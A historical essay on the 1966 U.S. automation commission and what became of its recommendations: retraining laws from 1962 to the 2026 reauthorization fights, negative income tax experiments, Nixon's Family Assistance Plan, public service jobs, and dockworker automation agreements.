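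The Commission took displacement seriously. An average of 3.9 million people were unemployed in 1964, but 14.1 million were unemployed at some point in the year, and between a third and a half of those had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely. The number of farmers and farmworkers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. The Commission said that many of those who left farming had exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto.

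The Commission described the labour market as a queue, with the workers employers most wanted at the front. When demand rises, employers hire from further back. Education can move a person forward, but it does not determine how many people employers hire. The Commission therefore recommended strong demand for most workers, public jobs for those at the back of the queue, and an income floor for people who could not or should not work.

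The Commission rejected the extreme forecast that machines would soon produce so much that paid jobs became obsolete. It wrote that the evidence did not support this view, which "diverts attention from the real problems of our country and the world". Herbert Simon had similarly complained that fear of automation used up worrying capacity needed for real problems. Neither gave evidence that any official or legislator had neglected another problem because of worry about automation. The Commission's complaint applied only to the extreme forecast. In the same paragraph it also rejected the complacent view that technology caused no serious social or economic problems, and much of its report is about poverty, discrimination, health and the cities.

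In his introduction, which was not an official part of the report, Bowen wrote that there "should be no thought" of deliberately slowing technology down. The Commission as a whole argued that holding productivity back might save some jobs in the short run but would lower wages and living standards, with uncertain effects on employment later.

The three union members accepted the analysis and most of the recommendations, but thought the report lacked "the tone of urgency" that its subject required. Young and Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, a public member, joined them. They believed that the country could afford to solve these problems and that the obstacles were political, since Americans acted far more quickly when they faced a military threat. Sporn and Patrick Haggerty, another business member, instead wanted more emphasis on technology's contributions, and regarded automation as a continuation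 of 200 years of progress.

In December 1966, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books raised a more fundamental objection to the report. The reviewer imagined a commission of horses meeting in 1907, when cars were just appearing. It would have seen employment and the supply of oats per horse rising for as long as anyone could remember, and would have recommended increasing demand to keep horses employed. The American horse population reached about 20 million in 1910. Then cars, trucks and tractors did the work better, and no amount of government spending could have brought the jobs back. The reviewer thought the Commission had avoided the possibility that machines could replace human workers in the same way, and the question of how to divide income between workers and the owners of machines, so that its members could agree.

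As the horse example shows, the Commission's arithmetic assumed that employers would still need people to meet rising demand. In 1966 they clearly did, and output per hour was rising by about 3 percent a year, far below the rate that would make workers unnecessary. Congress had also asked only about the next ten years. The Commission had good grounds for its answer over that period, but those grounds do not apply to a machine that can do nearly everything a worker can.

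### What the 1964 tax cut proved

The strongest evidence for the Commission's diagnosis was the fall in unemployment, from 5.4 percent when the tax cut took effect in early 1964 to 4.0 percent when the Commission finished its report. Bowen credited the tax cuts and other fiscal policies. The Commission called the experience "the best evidence" that growth could keep reducing unemployment.

It had looked much less convincing in April 1965, when Killingsworth reviewed the first year's results for the U.S. Congress. Unemployment had fallen only to 4.8 percent. The teenage rate was 14.5 percent, the same as a year before, and the Black rate had risen from 205 to 210 percent of the white rate. The Council had expected these groups to gain most. It now expected unemployment to average about 5 percent for the year, and Mangum saw no sign of a further decline.

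Then unemployment dropped to 4.1 percent by December. The least educated workers finally gained the most. The Commission reported that in 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent among workers with eight years of schooling or less, but only from 1.5 to 1.4 percent among college graduates. The Council had predicted this, while Killingsworth had expected the reverse. However, part of the improvement among the least educated may have come from their shrinking share of the labour force, which fell from 27 percent in 1962 to 23.4 percent in 1965.

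But by the second half of 1965, the United States was sending large numbers of troops to Vietnam. The first part of the fall in unemployment, to 4.8 percent, came too early for the build-up to explain much of it. The tax cut probably caused most of that decline, although it lowered unemployment only about as far as Killingsworth had said it would. The causes of the later decline are harder to separate. The Commission acknowledged that expansionary policy and the war had "combined to push the economy forward".

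Killingsworth later tried to separate the causes of the whole decline in unemployment, which ended at 3.3 percent in early 1969. In 1979 he estimated that the draft and the young men who enrolled in college because of the war had lowered the rate by 0.9 points. Job and training programmes whose participants the government began counting as employed in 1965 lowered it by another 0.5 points, and new definitions in 1967 lowered it by 0.2. Together these account for 1.6 points of the 2.1-point decline, or about three quarters. Killingsworth concluded that without them unemployment would have been about 4.9 percent.

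His estimate is a good reason not to credit the tax cut with everything that happened before 1969, but it weakens the demand explanation less. He also found that defence industries created about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968, which suggests that factories could find blue-collar workers once there was demand for their products. And a government without a war could have cut taxes again or spent more at home. The 1960s did not settle whether it could have reached 4 percent that way without inflation, because the tax cut worked alone for no more than about a year.

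The forecast of mass unemployment held up much worse than either side's position in that dispute. Computers and automatic machinery kept spreading, and unemployment fell anyway. Killingsworth argued that it would stop falling at around 5 percent, a much milder claim than that machines would make most workers unnecessary. He felt vindicated in July 1978, when unemployment was 5.7 percent and the Council's chairman said that policy had to aim at specific structural problems. By then the country had been through the oil shock of 1973–74 and a deep recession, so the 1970s were no clearer a test than the war years.

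## What became of the retraining law

Congress set the 1962 retraining law to expire in June 1965, but it lasted until 1973, when a new law replaced it. The federal government still pays for job training under a later successor, passed in 2014. The retraining law is therefore a good test of whether the automation scare created a lasting institution. The people the 1962 law served began to change almost at once.

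### Who came for training

The Labor Department first planned its courses for experienced workers, because its staff assumed that automation had caused much of the rise in unemployment. Ginzberg (1996) recalled in *MDTA and CETA* that within a year the department's researchers noticed how little education and skill many applicants had. Eli Ginzberg, a Columbia University economist, chaired the law's advisory committee and its successors from 1962 to 1981.

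The boom of the mid-1960s can't explain this discovery, because unemployment was still above 5 percent in 1963. If machines had been throwing large numbers of skilled people out of work, many of them should have applied for retraining. That few did is weak evidence against the forecast of mass unemployment. Skilled machinists may have preferred to look for another job rather than retrain on an allowance no higher than the average unemployment benefit. Some union representatives on Ginzberg's committee were also sceptical of federal training for skilled workers, which the craft unions regarded as their own responsibility.

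The boom then pushed the programme further in the same direction. *Job Training Programs* (Spar, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes how the needs of minorities, young people and the poor became more prominent as unemployment fell among white men. The Commission's picture of the labour market as a queue would predict this, since the people still looking for work in a boom tend to be those with the least schooling.

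Helping the poor had also been a purpose of the law from the start, though the administration didn't always say so publicly. When Kennedy met the advisory committee in September 1962, he named three groups the law could help most: victims of technological change, unskilled youths with little education, and older people who had lost their jobs. While the members waited to see him, Vice President Johnson told them how he had won over conservative southern senators. He had argued that the law would help poor Black southerners support themselves and promised that the administration wouldn't publicize this goal. Ginzberg was writing more than thirty years later, but if he remembered correctly, helping displaced workers was partly a publicly acceptable reason for a law that had other purposes too.

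By its tenth year the programme had taken in school dropouts, prisoners, city teenagers who needed summer income and soldiers returning from Vietnam. Each expansion also gave someone a reason to defend the budget. Community organizations ran their own courses, and aerospace companies bid for contracts to run the Job Corps, a residential programme for poor young people that Congress created in 1964.

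There wasn't enough money to teach this wider group properly. Nearly half of it went on allowances, and the average trainee stayed only 22 weeks, although the law allowed up to 52. Many needed basic schooling before they could learn a trade. Ginzberg thought 22 weeks was much too short to make them competitive even for an entry-level job.

### The end of the automation office

The Labor Department's automation office did not last as long as the law. Kremen dates its creation to April 1961, but the National Archives' *Records of the Employment and Training Administration* dates the formal order to 25 October. In June 1962 it became the Office of Manpower, Automation and Training. Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz abolished it on 14 December 1965 and gave its work to the Office of Manpower Policy, Evaluation, and Research.

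"Automation" had therefore been in the office's title for just over four years. The Commission had not yet published its report, so its findings can't have been the reason for the change, but unemployment had already fallen to 4.1 percent. The research continued. Records from the mid-1960s include studies of aviation and military manpower and an evaluation of people who had enrolled under the retraining law. The replacement office lasted less than two years, but by 1969 the department had another office for policy, evaluation and research, which it renamed in 1982.

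### Four successor laws

| Law | Main aim | Who ran the training | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manpower Development and Training Act, 1962 | Displaced workers at first, then the disadvantaged | Labor Department, through state agencies and local trainers | About $435 million authorized through June 1965 |
| Comprehensive Employment and Training Act, 1973 | The disadvantaged, then the unemployed generally during a recession | Mostly city and county governments | About $12 billion a year in the late 1970s, much of it for public jobs |
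| Job Training Partnership Act, 1982 | People who were hard to employ, with a separate programme for displaced workers | States and local areas, with councils that included employers | About $3.8 billion in 1983, the year of transition |
| Workforce Investment Act, 1998 | Anyone seeking work, through local job centres | States and local areas, with vouchers for trainees | Nearly doubled for 2009–10, then cut back |
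| Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, 2014 | Much the same, with more emphasis on credentials that employers recognize | Much the same | About $2.9 billion in 2026 for the three main grants |

By the late 1960s the Labor Department was struggling to manage thousands of training contracts. The 1973 act combined most of the programmes and passed the money to states and to local governments with at least 100,000 people. In *The Many Lives of Federal Job Training*, Mullin (2022) notes that the federal government kept considerable control, because local officials had to submit annual plans and follow federal formulas about whom to serve.

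Soon after the act took effect, the country entered a deep recession, and Congress began using the programme to fight unemployment in general. It added emergency public service jobs in 1974, and by 1977 these made up a much larger part of the programme than training. Ginzberg testified that the jobs should go to people from low-income families. He got no support, and suspected that Democratic leaders wanted to tell voters they had helped all the unemployed. The law had begun as a response to automation and later focused on poverty, but it was now mainly a response to the recession. In 1978 Congress directed the programme back towards the poor.

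Federal spending on employment and training peaked in these years at more than 0.4 percent of GDP, but the 1973 act's programmes spent less per person than those of the 1960s. Local officials favoured short courses and help with job searches, which found people work without adding much to their skills. Newspapers reported incompetence and fraud. Ginzberg believed most of the stories but disagreed with the general impression of failure, because most of the money reached poor people. He admitted that few of them moved into regular jobs.

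Ginzberg believed that President Ronald Reagan would have ended the programme if the National Alliance of Business had not intervened. According to Spar, funding fell from $7.6 billion in fiscal 1981 to $3.1 billion a year later. Public service jobs accounted for about $2.4 billion of that cut, so training and youth programmes lost around $2 billion.

Under the 1982 act, local programmes were judged by how many trainees found work and what they earned. This gave administrators a reason to choose applicants who would have found jobs anyway, a practice known as cream skimming. The programmes still mostly served the intended group. In 1985, 92 percent of participants came from poor families and 41 percent had dropped out of high school.

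Displaced workers also got their own programme again. According to CLASP, an anti-poverty organization, Congress overhauled it in 1988, and further changes in the 1990s made it more important. The programme served people who had lost their jobs for many reasons, so it revived the retraining law's original purpose without any special connection to automation.

The 1998 act opened the system to people of all incomes through "one-stop" centres, where they could get job advice and apply for training. Some could choose their own course with a voucher. Mullin reports that some observers consider the 2014 act largely a continuation of this system.

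Neither consolidation produced a single programme. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, counted 43 employment and training programmes in nine agencies. Together they had committed $13.9 billion in 2017, or $87 for each American worker, and 39 of them offered job counselling and assessment. American spending on such programmes had been around 0.1 percent of GDP during the previous decade, close to the levels in Australia, Canada and Japan but well below those in Denmark and Germany.

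### What evaluators found

It's hard to tell whether training works by comparing people who took a course with people who didn't. The trainees may have been more determined to begin with, or an administrator may have picked them because they looked easy to place in a job. Gordon Lafer of the University of Oregon told Mullin that some programmes don't count trainees as having finished until they have a job, which hides the failures.

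Researchers have therefore run many experiments in which they offer training places to some applicants at random and compare them with the rest. These experiments are imperfect because some people who win a place never turn up, and some who are refused one find training elsewhere. Evaluators visiting a community college in Corpus Christi, Texas, found two applicants in the same class, one who had been offered a place and one who had been refused.

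Suppose a course raises earnings by $1,000 a year. If 70 of every 100 people offered a place attend, and 30 of every 100 people refused a place take a similar course elsewhere, average earnings in the two groups will differ by only $400. The difference measured in an experiment can therefore be small even when the course helps the people who take it.

Mullin describes two surveys of the research, from 2003 and 2016. In the first, Robert LaLonde found that federal programmes had consistently improved the job prospects of disadvantaged women, at a cost low enough that they might deserve expansion. The results for disadvantaged young people were discouraging. The programmes had done little to reduce poverty, mainly, LaLonde thought, because they were small. Most gave people much less than the equivalent of a year of school.

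The second survey, by Burt Barnow and Jeffrey Smith, covered the programmes of the 1998 act. They found that the adult programme raised the earnings of both men and women, probably by enough to justify the cost, but that the programme for displaced workers seemed to do more harm than good.

The training did worst for the kind of worker the 1962 law was first designed to help. One likely reason is that displaced workers already have experience that employers want, and time in a classroom delays their return to work. A short course also can't replace the skills and seniority someone built up over twenty years at one plant. Longer training might do better. Ginzberg recalled health aides who became licensed practical nurses after a year's course and roughly doubled their wages, but he didn't compare them with similar people who hadn't taken it.

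### Help for workers displaced by imports

In 1962, the same year it passed the retraining law, Congress used the Trade Expansion Act to create a separate programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Unlike the retraining law, it based eligibility on why a worker had lost his job. A steelworker could qualify if he lost his job to imports, but not if he lost it to a new rolling mill.

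The Trade Act of the 1970s and later amendments offered these workers training, income support, help finding a job and, unlike the retraining law, money to move. At first, a small part of the 1973 act funded the training. In 1981 Congress authorised a separate training budget for the programme, which was $25 million the following year. In 2009 Congress extended eligibility to more kinds of workers.

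Barnow and Smith thought the programme's results were poor enough that the country should look for a more efficient way to compensate people who lose from trade. Congress let the programme's authorization lapse in July 2022, and the Labor Department could no longer admit new groups of workers.

The 1962 trade programme kept its purpose for sixty years and then closed to newcomers. The retraining law of the same year quickly lost its purpose, but its successors stayed open. Two cases can't establish a rule, but a programme that can serve almost anyone is easier to defend when the worry that prompted it fades.

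### Training law in late 2026

Congress has recently tried twice to renew the 2014 act. In April 2024 the House passed a bill by 378 votes to 26, and staff from both chambers negotiated a compromise. ACCT (2026), which represents community college trustees, reports that Congress dropped the compromise from a spending bill that December.

House Republicans introduced a new version, *A Stronger Workforce for America Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), in April. It cleared committee by 19 votes to 14 along party lines. Democrats complained that moving some adult learning programmes to the Labor Department would help to dismantle the Department of Education, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP Workforce Training Bill Advances Through House Committee* (2026). Evans thinks the changes from the 2024 compromise make passage unlikely, in *WIOA Reauthorization is Back, but Partisan Changes Complicate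 its Path Forward* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The grants are under threat. Michigan Works! Southwest's *FY27 Labor-HHS Appropriations*, a lobbying sheet from a state workforce association, gives the 2026 amounts as $876 million for adults, $948 million for young people and $1.096 billion for displaced (officially "dislocated") workers.

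The White House wants to cut the Labor Department's discretionary budget by 25.9 percent in 2027. Under the department's plan, a single Make America Skilled Again grant of $3.425 billion would replace 12 programmes, and recipients would have to spend at least a tenth of it on apprenticeships. Michigan Works! Southwest calculates that the grant is $1.2 billion less than the programmes get now. According to the National Skills Coalition, which campaigns for training, Congress turned down a similar merger for 2026, when the administration asked for $2.97 billion.

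House appropriators left the merged grant out of their 2027 bill but proposed deep cuts of their own. House Appropriations Committee Democrats calculate that the bill would reduce the main state grants by 62 percent, to $1.1 billion. According to NAWB's *FY27 House Labor HHS Education Subcommittee Proposes Steep Workforce Cuts*, it would end the youth programme and almost all of the adult programme but leave the displaced worker programme largely intact. Barnow and Smith's evidence supports the opposite priorities. They studied the programmes under the 1998 act, but the later law changed little.

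Congress has not yet settled the 2027 budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee finished releasing its draft spending bills on 16 November, and a stopgap law keeps spending at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to NACo's *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (2026).

Legislators now cite AI as a reason for training, but mostly in new bills. In June, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed tax credits for companies that train and hire workers, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce* (2026). In October, Senator Ron Wyden proposed extending unemployment benefits to 52 weeks, twice the current limit, when unemployment rises sharply. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) linked the proposal to fears of AI layoffs. His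 bill, the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), includes "transition wages for retraining", which resemble the 1962 law's allowances.

Two senators, one from each party, want better data on how AI affects work, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). In 1955, Patman's subcommittee asked for better statistics on automation.

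*Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, a November 2026 paper from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, is more cautious. It accepts that the pace and scale of job losses from AI are uncertain but argues that this is no excuse for failing to help workers now. Supporters of a policy justified this way would have less to explain if the predicted losses didn't arrive.

Supporters of changing the main programmes have relied on other arguments. The Department of Labor defends its merged grant as more efficient and better for workers. *Education & Workforce Committee Unveils WIOA Reauthorization* (2026), from the House Committee on Education & Workforce, quotes a statement by Tim Walberg, the Michigan Republican who introduced the 2026 renewal bill. He said that the workforce was "evolving rapidly" but did not mention AI in that statement. The House has proposed cutting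 most of the money for the retraining law's successors despite worry about AI and jobs, although that worry may have helped to protect the part for displaced workers.

### Survival, purpose and money

The retraining law lasted eleven years, and Congress has since replaced it with a series of other laws rather than abandon federal training. The Manpower Administration, which Wirtz set up in 1963 to oversee federal training programmes, became the Employment and Training Administration in 1975 and still runs many of them.

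The retraining law served its purpose badly. Within about a year, officials began to shift their focus away from workers displaced by automation. Later laws restored help for displaced workers, but as one programme among several, and evaluators found that it worked poorly.

Funding has fallen from more than 0.4 percent of GDP in the late 1970s to about 0.1 percent. Much of the spending at that peak paid for public jobs, however, so this comparison exaggerates how much training the country lost. The National Skills Coalition calculates that funding for the Labor Department's workforce programmes has also fallen by nearly half over the last 25 years, after inflation.

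Training spending per worker is roughly back to its 1962 level. Ginzberg reckoned that the $12 billion a year of the late 1970s was 50 times the retraining law's first appropriation, after inflation. That puts the first appropriation at about $240 million in late-1970s dollars, or a little over $1 billion today. The three main grants came to $2.9 billion in 2026, for a labour force more than twice as large. The House bill would cut spending by more than half.

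Lafer argues that training programmes survive because they let politicians claim to be helping workers without spending much. The budget history fits his view, since the expensive version lasted less than a decade while the cheaper ones have lasted more than forty years.

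## What became of guaranteed incomes, public jobs and union automation agreements

Congress chose retraining as its remedy for automation almost three years before the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress first met. In 1966 the Commission recommended much more, including a guaranteed income and half a million public jobs. A 2014 post on the blog Conversable Economist described the Commission's account of the problem as modern-sounding but its recommendations as "fairly extreme" by later standards.

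The table lists the Commission's main recommendations on jobs and incomes. "Adopted" means that the country ended up with roughly what the Commission wanted, whether or not the Commission persuaded anyone.

| Recommendation | Fate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Enough demand to cut unemployment to 3.5 percent or less by early 1967 | Adopted, late | Unemployment fell below 3.5 percent in late 1968, during the Vietnam war |
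| Stronger enforcement of the ban on job discrimination | Adopted | A 1972 law let the federal enforcement agency sue employers |
| A study of insurance for private pensions | Adopted | Congress created a federal pension insurer in 1974 |
| Public jobs for people whom employers passed over | Tried and dropped | Programmes ran from 1971 to 1981 |
| A national computerized system for matching workers to jobs | Tried and dropped | The Labor Department closed its online job bank in 2007 |
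| Permanent help with moving for workers in declining areas | Tried for one group | Workers displaced by imports could get it, but the programme closed to new groups in 2022 |
| A floor under family income | Never adopted | Congress created narrower programmes instead |
| Fourteen years of free public education | Never adopted | Some states now offer free community college |
| A federal takeover of the state employment services | Never adopted | States still run them |
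| Regional development led by the Federal Reserve banks | Never adopted | |
| A national body to monitor social change | Never adopted | |

### The negative income tax experiments

The Commission based its case for an income floor on the needs of families without a breadwinner and people too old or too disabled to work, rather than on machines taking jobs. Fewer than a quarter of the 35 million Americans in poverty received any public assistance, and those who did usually lost a dollar of it for every dollar they earned. The Commission asked Congress to give "serious study" to a negative income tax, under which the government pays people with low incomes instead of taxing them. It would cost from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year, depending on the version.

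The formula for the benefit is B = G − tY. G is the guarantee, the amount a family receives if it has no other income. Y is the family's income, and t is the share of each extra dollar that the government takes back by reducing the benefit. Suppose G is $6,000 and t is 50 percent. A family that earns $4,000 receives $4,000 in benefits, for a total of $8,000, so it is better off working. The benefit reaches zero at an income of $12,000, which is G divided by t. To strengthen the incentive to work, the government could lower t to 25 percent, but then families would receive benefits until they earned $24,000, and the program would cost much more.

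Researchers tested guaranteed incomes in four experiments, paying a negative income tax to some low-income families and comparing how much they worked with a control group. *The negative income tax* (Moffitt 1981) summarized the results. On average, the guarantee was about equal to the poverty line, and payments fell by about 50 cents for each dollar a family earned.

| Sites | Years | Sample | Who took part |
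|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | 1968–72 | 1,300 | Married couples |
| Rural North Carolina and Iowa | 1970–72 | 800 | Married couples |
| Seattle and Denver | 1970–78 | 4,800 | All family types |
| Gary, Indiana | 1971–74 | 1,800 | Black couples and single mothers |

People generally worked less when they received the payments. Moffitt put the reduction at 1 to 8 percent of hours for husbands and 12 to 28 percent for single mothers. Estimates for wives ran from almost nothing to 55 percent, though he suspected the highest was a statistical fluke. In Seattle and Denver, the largest experiment, hours fell by about 5 percent for husbands, 12 percent for single mothers and 15 percent for wives.

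Most men did not change their hours. The reduction came mainly from a small number who stopped working for a time, usually because they took longer to find their next job. Gary is the most relevant case for displacement, because its steel mills laid off many workers early in the experiment. As jobs came back, people in both groups returned to work, but those with the guarantee returned more slowly. Moffitt thought they were probably using the guarantee as unemployment insurance. A longer search might have led to better jobs, but the experiments found no increase in earnings while they lasted.

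These estimates have several weaknesses. Most families knew that the payments would stop after three years. Some in Seattle and Denver had a five-year guarantee and cut their work substantially more, so a permanent programme with equally generous payments might have had larger effects. But single mothers in Gary who received payments seem to have concealed some of their earnings, and correcting for this reduced the estimated fall in their work from 28 percent to about 9 percent. The experiments measured how many people would give up work if they had a guaranteed income, but could not show how such an income would perform if employers no longer needed most workers, the situation described in the Triple Revolution memorandum.

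### Nixon's Family Assistance Plan

In August 1969, before the results were in, President Nixon proposed a Family Assistance Plan that would pay $1,600 a year to a family of four with no income. In *Guaranteed Income*, Guerra-Pujol (2020) considers it a negative income tax under another name. Nixon told television viewers that it was not a guaranteed income and presented it as "workfare", although many people would have been exempt from its work requirement.

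The House passed the bill by 243 to 155 in April 1970. Wilbur Mills, the Arkansas Democrat who chaired the House tax committee, had rewritten parts of it and prevented amendments on the floor. Members from the eleven former Confederate states voted 79 to 17 against it.

The bill then went to the Senate Finance Committee, whose chairman, Russell Long of Louisiana, thought it would reward people for not working. John Williams, the committee's senior Republican, argued that some families would become poorer by earning more, because they would abruptly lose public housing or Medicaid, the health programme for the poor, once their earnings passed a certain level. Guerra-Pujol calls Williams's calculations flawed and misleading but accepts that the problem was real. Nixon's officials could not solve it without abolishing benefits that Democrats wanted to keep, and their revised bill cost more than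 the first.

Liberals on the committee thought $1,600 was too little, and one of them, Fred Harris of Oklahoma, voted against the bill for that reason. The economist Milton Friedman, who had made the negative income tax popular among conservatives, withdrew his support because the plan would add to existing programmes instead of replacing them. By July Nixon had changed his mind. His chief of staff wrote in his diary that the president wanted Democrats to kill the plan because the country couldn't afford it. The committee rejected the bill in November by 10 votes to 6.

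Guerra-Pujol blames Long for the plan's failure, and there is some evidence that the committee was the main obstacle. Daniel Patrick Moynihan believed that at least 60 senators would have voted for the plan, though he was not neutral, having championed it as a White House adviser. The full Senate never voted on it. Two senators tried to attach it to a Social Security bill in December, but a filibuster over foreign aid used up the time.

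Nixon tried again in 1971 with a version that guaranteed $2,400 to a family of four (Time, *The Nixon and Mills Bill*). The House passed it, but it failed again in the Finance Committee, and the administration gave up in 1972 (Nixon Library, 2023).

The experiments' findings came too late to defeat the plan. The Senate Finance Committee's *Materials Related to Welfare Research and Experimentation* (1978) dates the final report on New Jersey to December 1973 and notes that people still disagreed about what the experiments had shown. In Guerra-Pujol's account, the arguments over the plan were about welfare, work and cost, and automation played no part.

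### What Congress created instead

Two smaller programmes came out of the defeat. The second version of Nixon's bill became law in 1972 without its family plan and created Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment to poor people who are elderly, blind or disabled. The Social Security Administration's *1972 Amendments* describes this as the final outcome of Nixon's much broader proposal. Only one member of Congress voted against the final bill.

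Long designed the other programme. He wanted a "work bonus" that would pay low earners more as they worked more. The Senate passed it in 1972, 1973 and 1974, and the House agreed in 1975, when it became the earned income tax credit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC)* (2018), a parent at first received 10 percent of the first $4,000 of earnings, up to $400, and the credit shrank to zero as income rose from $4,000 to $8,000. Congress initially approved it for one year, partly to stimulate the economy in a recession, and made it permanent in 1978. By 2018 it was one of the largest federal anti-poverty programmes.

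A negative income tax pays most to a family with no earnings, while the tax credit pays such a family nothing. *The Institutional Origins of "Workfarist" Social Policy* (2007) argues that Congress changed the character of public assistance between 1971 and 1975 through these two programmes and work requirements for people on welfare. Congress passed these measures with little debate, whereas Nixon had announced his plan on national television.

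### Government as the employer of last resort

The Commission wanted Congress to start with about $2 billion for 500,000 full-time public jobs and to expand the programme over five years. The federal government would pay, but hospitals, schools, parks and local governments would do most of the hiring. The Commission estimated that these employers could use 5.3 million people with relatively few skills.

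Congress waited until there was a recession to pass a public jobs bill. Nixon vetoed one in 1970 but accepted another in 1971, when unemployment reached 6 percent. The law listed people who had lost their jobs to technological change among the groups that deserved fair treatment, along with veterans, the young, people over 45, migrant workers, former prisoners and several others. Cook, Adams and Rawlins (1985), in *The Public Service Employment Program*, conclude that there was essentially no targeting. About three quarters of those hired had finished high school, because local governments chose people who would fit easily into their existing staff.

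Congress expanded public employment during the much deeper recession of 1974–75, and again under President Jimmy Carter in 1977. The number of these jobs peaked at 755,000 in April 1978, about 50 percent more than the Commission had proposed as a starting point.

The main criticism of public jobs was substitution. A city that needs ten street cleaners can hire them with federal money and spend its own on something else, so the federal government pays for ten jobs without adding any. The National Research Council's *Developing Manpower Legislation* (1978), a memoir by a Labor Department official, describes how the 1975 recession made this harder to police, because cities short of tax revenue were laying off regular employees while receiving federal money to hire new ones. Rehired city workers never made up more than a tenth of the programme nationally, but in some cities they made up half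 or more. The official thought this had given the whole programme a "rip-off" reputation. His department had doubted public jobs from the beginning, so he was not impartial, but Congress had become suspicious too.

In 1976 Congress therefore reserved most new places for people with low incomes who had been out of work for months, and required many of them to work on separate projects lasting up to a year. In 1978 it tightened the limits on pay, restricted how long people could stay and required more spending on training. This brought the programme closer to what the Commission had wanted, but local governments became less enthusiastic. They had valued it as a way to provide services, a purpose the law no longer mentioned. Participation fell by 150,000 in the year to August 1979 and by another 150,000 after the time limits took effect.

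The CETA public jobs programme was already shrinking when President Reagan took office. His administration complained of fraud, high costs and how few participants moved into ordinary jobs, and the last of the public jobs ended on 30 September 1981. GAO's *Implementation of the Phaseout of CETA Public Service Jobs* (1982), a review by the federal auditors, found that 44.9 percent of former participants were working afterwards. The review had no comparison group, so that figure doesn't show whether the programme had helped them. The training law that Congress passed in 1982 prohibited public service employment.

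Warnings about AI job losses have revived the idea of a federal job guarantee. In October 2026 Representative Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, reintroduced a resolution calling for a guarantee that would pay at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). Like the programmes of the 1970s, it would be administered locally.

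### A national body to watch social change

The Commission also suggested that a national body of private citizens from different interest groups continue its kind of work by monitoring social change, forecasting trends and describing the policies available. The body would have no power to plan, and the Commission did not endorse any particular format for it.

Philip Sporn, the electricity executive, objected that a single official agency for studying national goals would be "the denial of the essence of a free society", because it would hand a public debate to a select elite. He preferred temporary commissions with limited purposes. Five other members, including the three union leaders, thought the proposal too weak. They wanted national economic planning like that in Western Europe and Canada, although without compulsion.

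Congress never created the body. Nixon set up a small White House staff on national goals in 1969, but it dissolved after publishing one report the following year.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its members on the likely effects of new technology. Its documented origins lie elsewhere, though it looks like a more successful descendant of the Commission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Document of the Day* (2009) cites a congressional history saying that a House science committee began serious work on the idea in 1965, before the Commission reported. One of its subcommittees published a report on the side effects of inventions in October 1966, and the subcommittee's chairman, Emilio Daddario of Connecticut, introduced a bill the next year. Resources' *The Genie in the Bottle* says the final law largely followed the advice of a 1969 National Academy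 of Sciences panel. An encyclopedia entry, *Office of Technology Assessment*, gives pesticides, unsafe cars and the arms race as the background to Daddario's campaign.

None of these accounts traces the Office to the Commission. Daddario's subcommittee published its report eight months after the Commission's, so the Commission may have influenced it. But the Commission imagined private citizens debating national goals in public, while the Office employed experts to answer questions from Congress. More likely, both grew out of a general unease about technology in the mid-1960s.

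The Office did not last either. In 1995 Republicans who wanted to cut spending argued that the Congressional Research Service could do much of its work, as the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* recounts, and Congress stopped funding it. The law that created the Office is still in force, so Congress could revive it just by funding it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the Office did not reopen.

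### What unions won for themselves

The Commission believed that employers and unions would have to do most of the adjusting themselves, and by 1966 there were two well-known examples.

Armour, the meat packer, set up its automation fund in a 1959 contract with two unions after it had closed several plants. A committee of company and union representatives under a neutral chairman used the money to study displacement, retrain workers and place them in jobs. It found that retraining could help only a minority of them. A later contract gave workers ninety days' notice of plant closures and the right to transfer to other plants, but Armour kept closing plants through the 1960s.

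West Coast longshoremen had a stronger position because they could stop the ports. In October 1960 their union, led by Harry Bridges, agreed to let employers introduce machinery and abandon rules that required unnecessary work, such as unloading and restacking cargo already on pallets. The employers promised not to lay off any fully registered longshoreman because of the new methods. They also paid about $29 million over five and a half years for early retirement, retirement bonuses and guaranteed minimum weekly earnings. The agreement shared the gains from machinery with the men already on the docks, but it did much less for casual workers and nothing for people who might have become longshoremen later. Buckingham had told Congress in 1955 that the people who lose from automation are often those who are never hired.

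Dockworkers still bargain over automation. A 2008 contract gave West Coast employers the right to install automated equipment, and some terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach now move containers with driverless machines. A different union struck East and Gulf coast ports for three days in October 2024. Its new contract, which runs until September 2030, raises pay by about 62 percent and bans fully automated equipment. Employers may introduce partly automated cranes, but must add workers when they do.

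### Why some measures lasted

Cost alone does not explain which programmes lasted. Expensive public jobs programmes disappeared, but so did the inexpensive Office of Technology Assessment. The tax credit began with a maximum of $400 and eventually cost far more than the Commission's jobs programme would have. Starting small probably helped it survive, because its opponents had less to attack.

Having an agency that already knew how to do the work also helped. The tax authorities pay the tax credit, and the Social Security Administration pays Supplemental Security Income. Public jobs depended on hundreds of local governments whose interests differed from those of Congress. But the closure of the Office shows that having an agency is not enough.

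Organized supporters mattered more. Local governments defended the public jobs programme until Congress made it less useful to them, and the unemployed people it was meant for had no comparable lobby. Many of the families who stood to gain most from Nixon's guaranteed income plan lived in the South, where most representatives opposed it. The longshoremen could renew their automation agreement every few years by threatening to strike, and it is the only one of these measures that has lasted as a response to automation itself.

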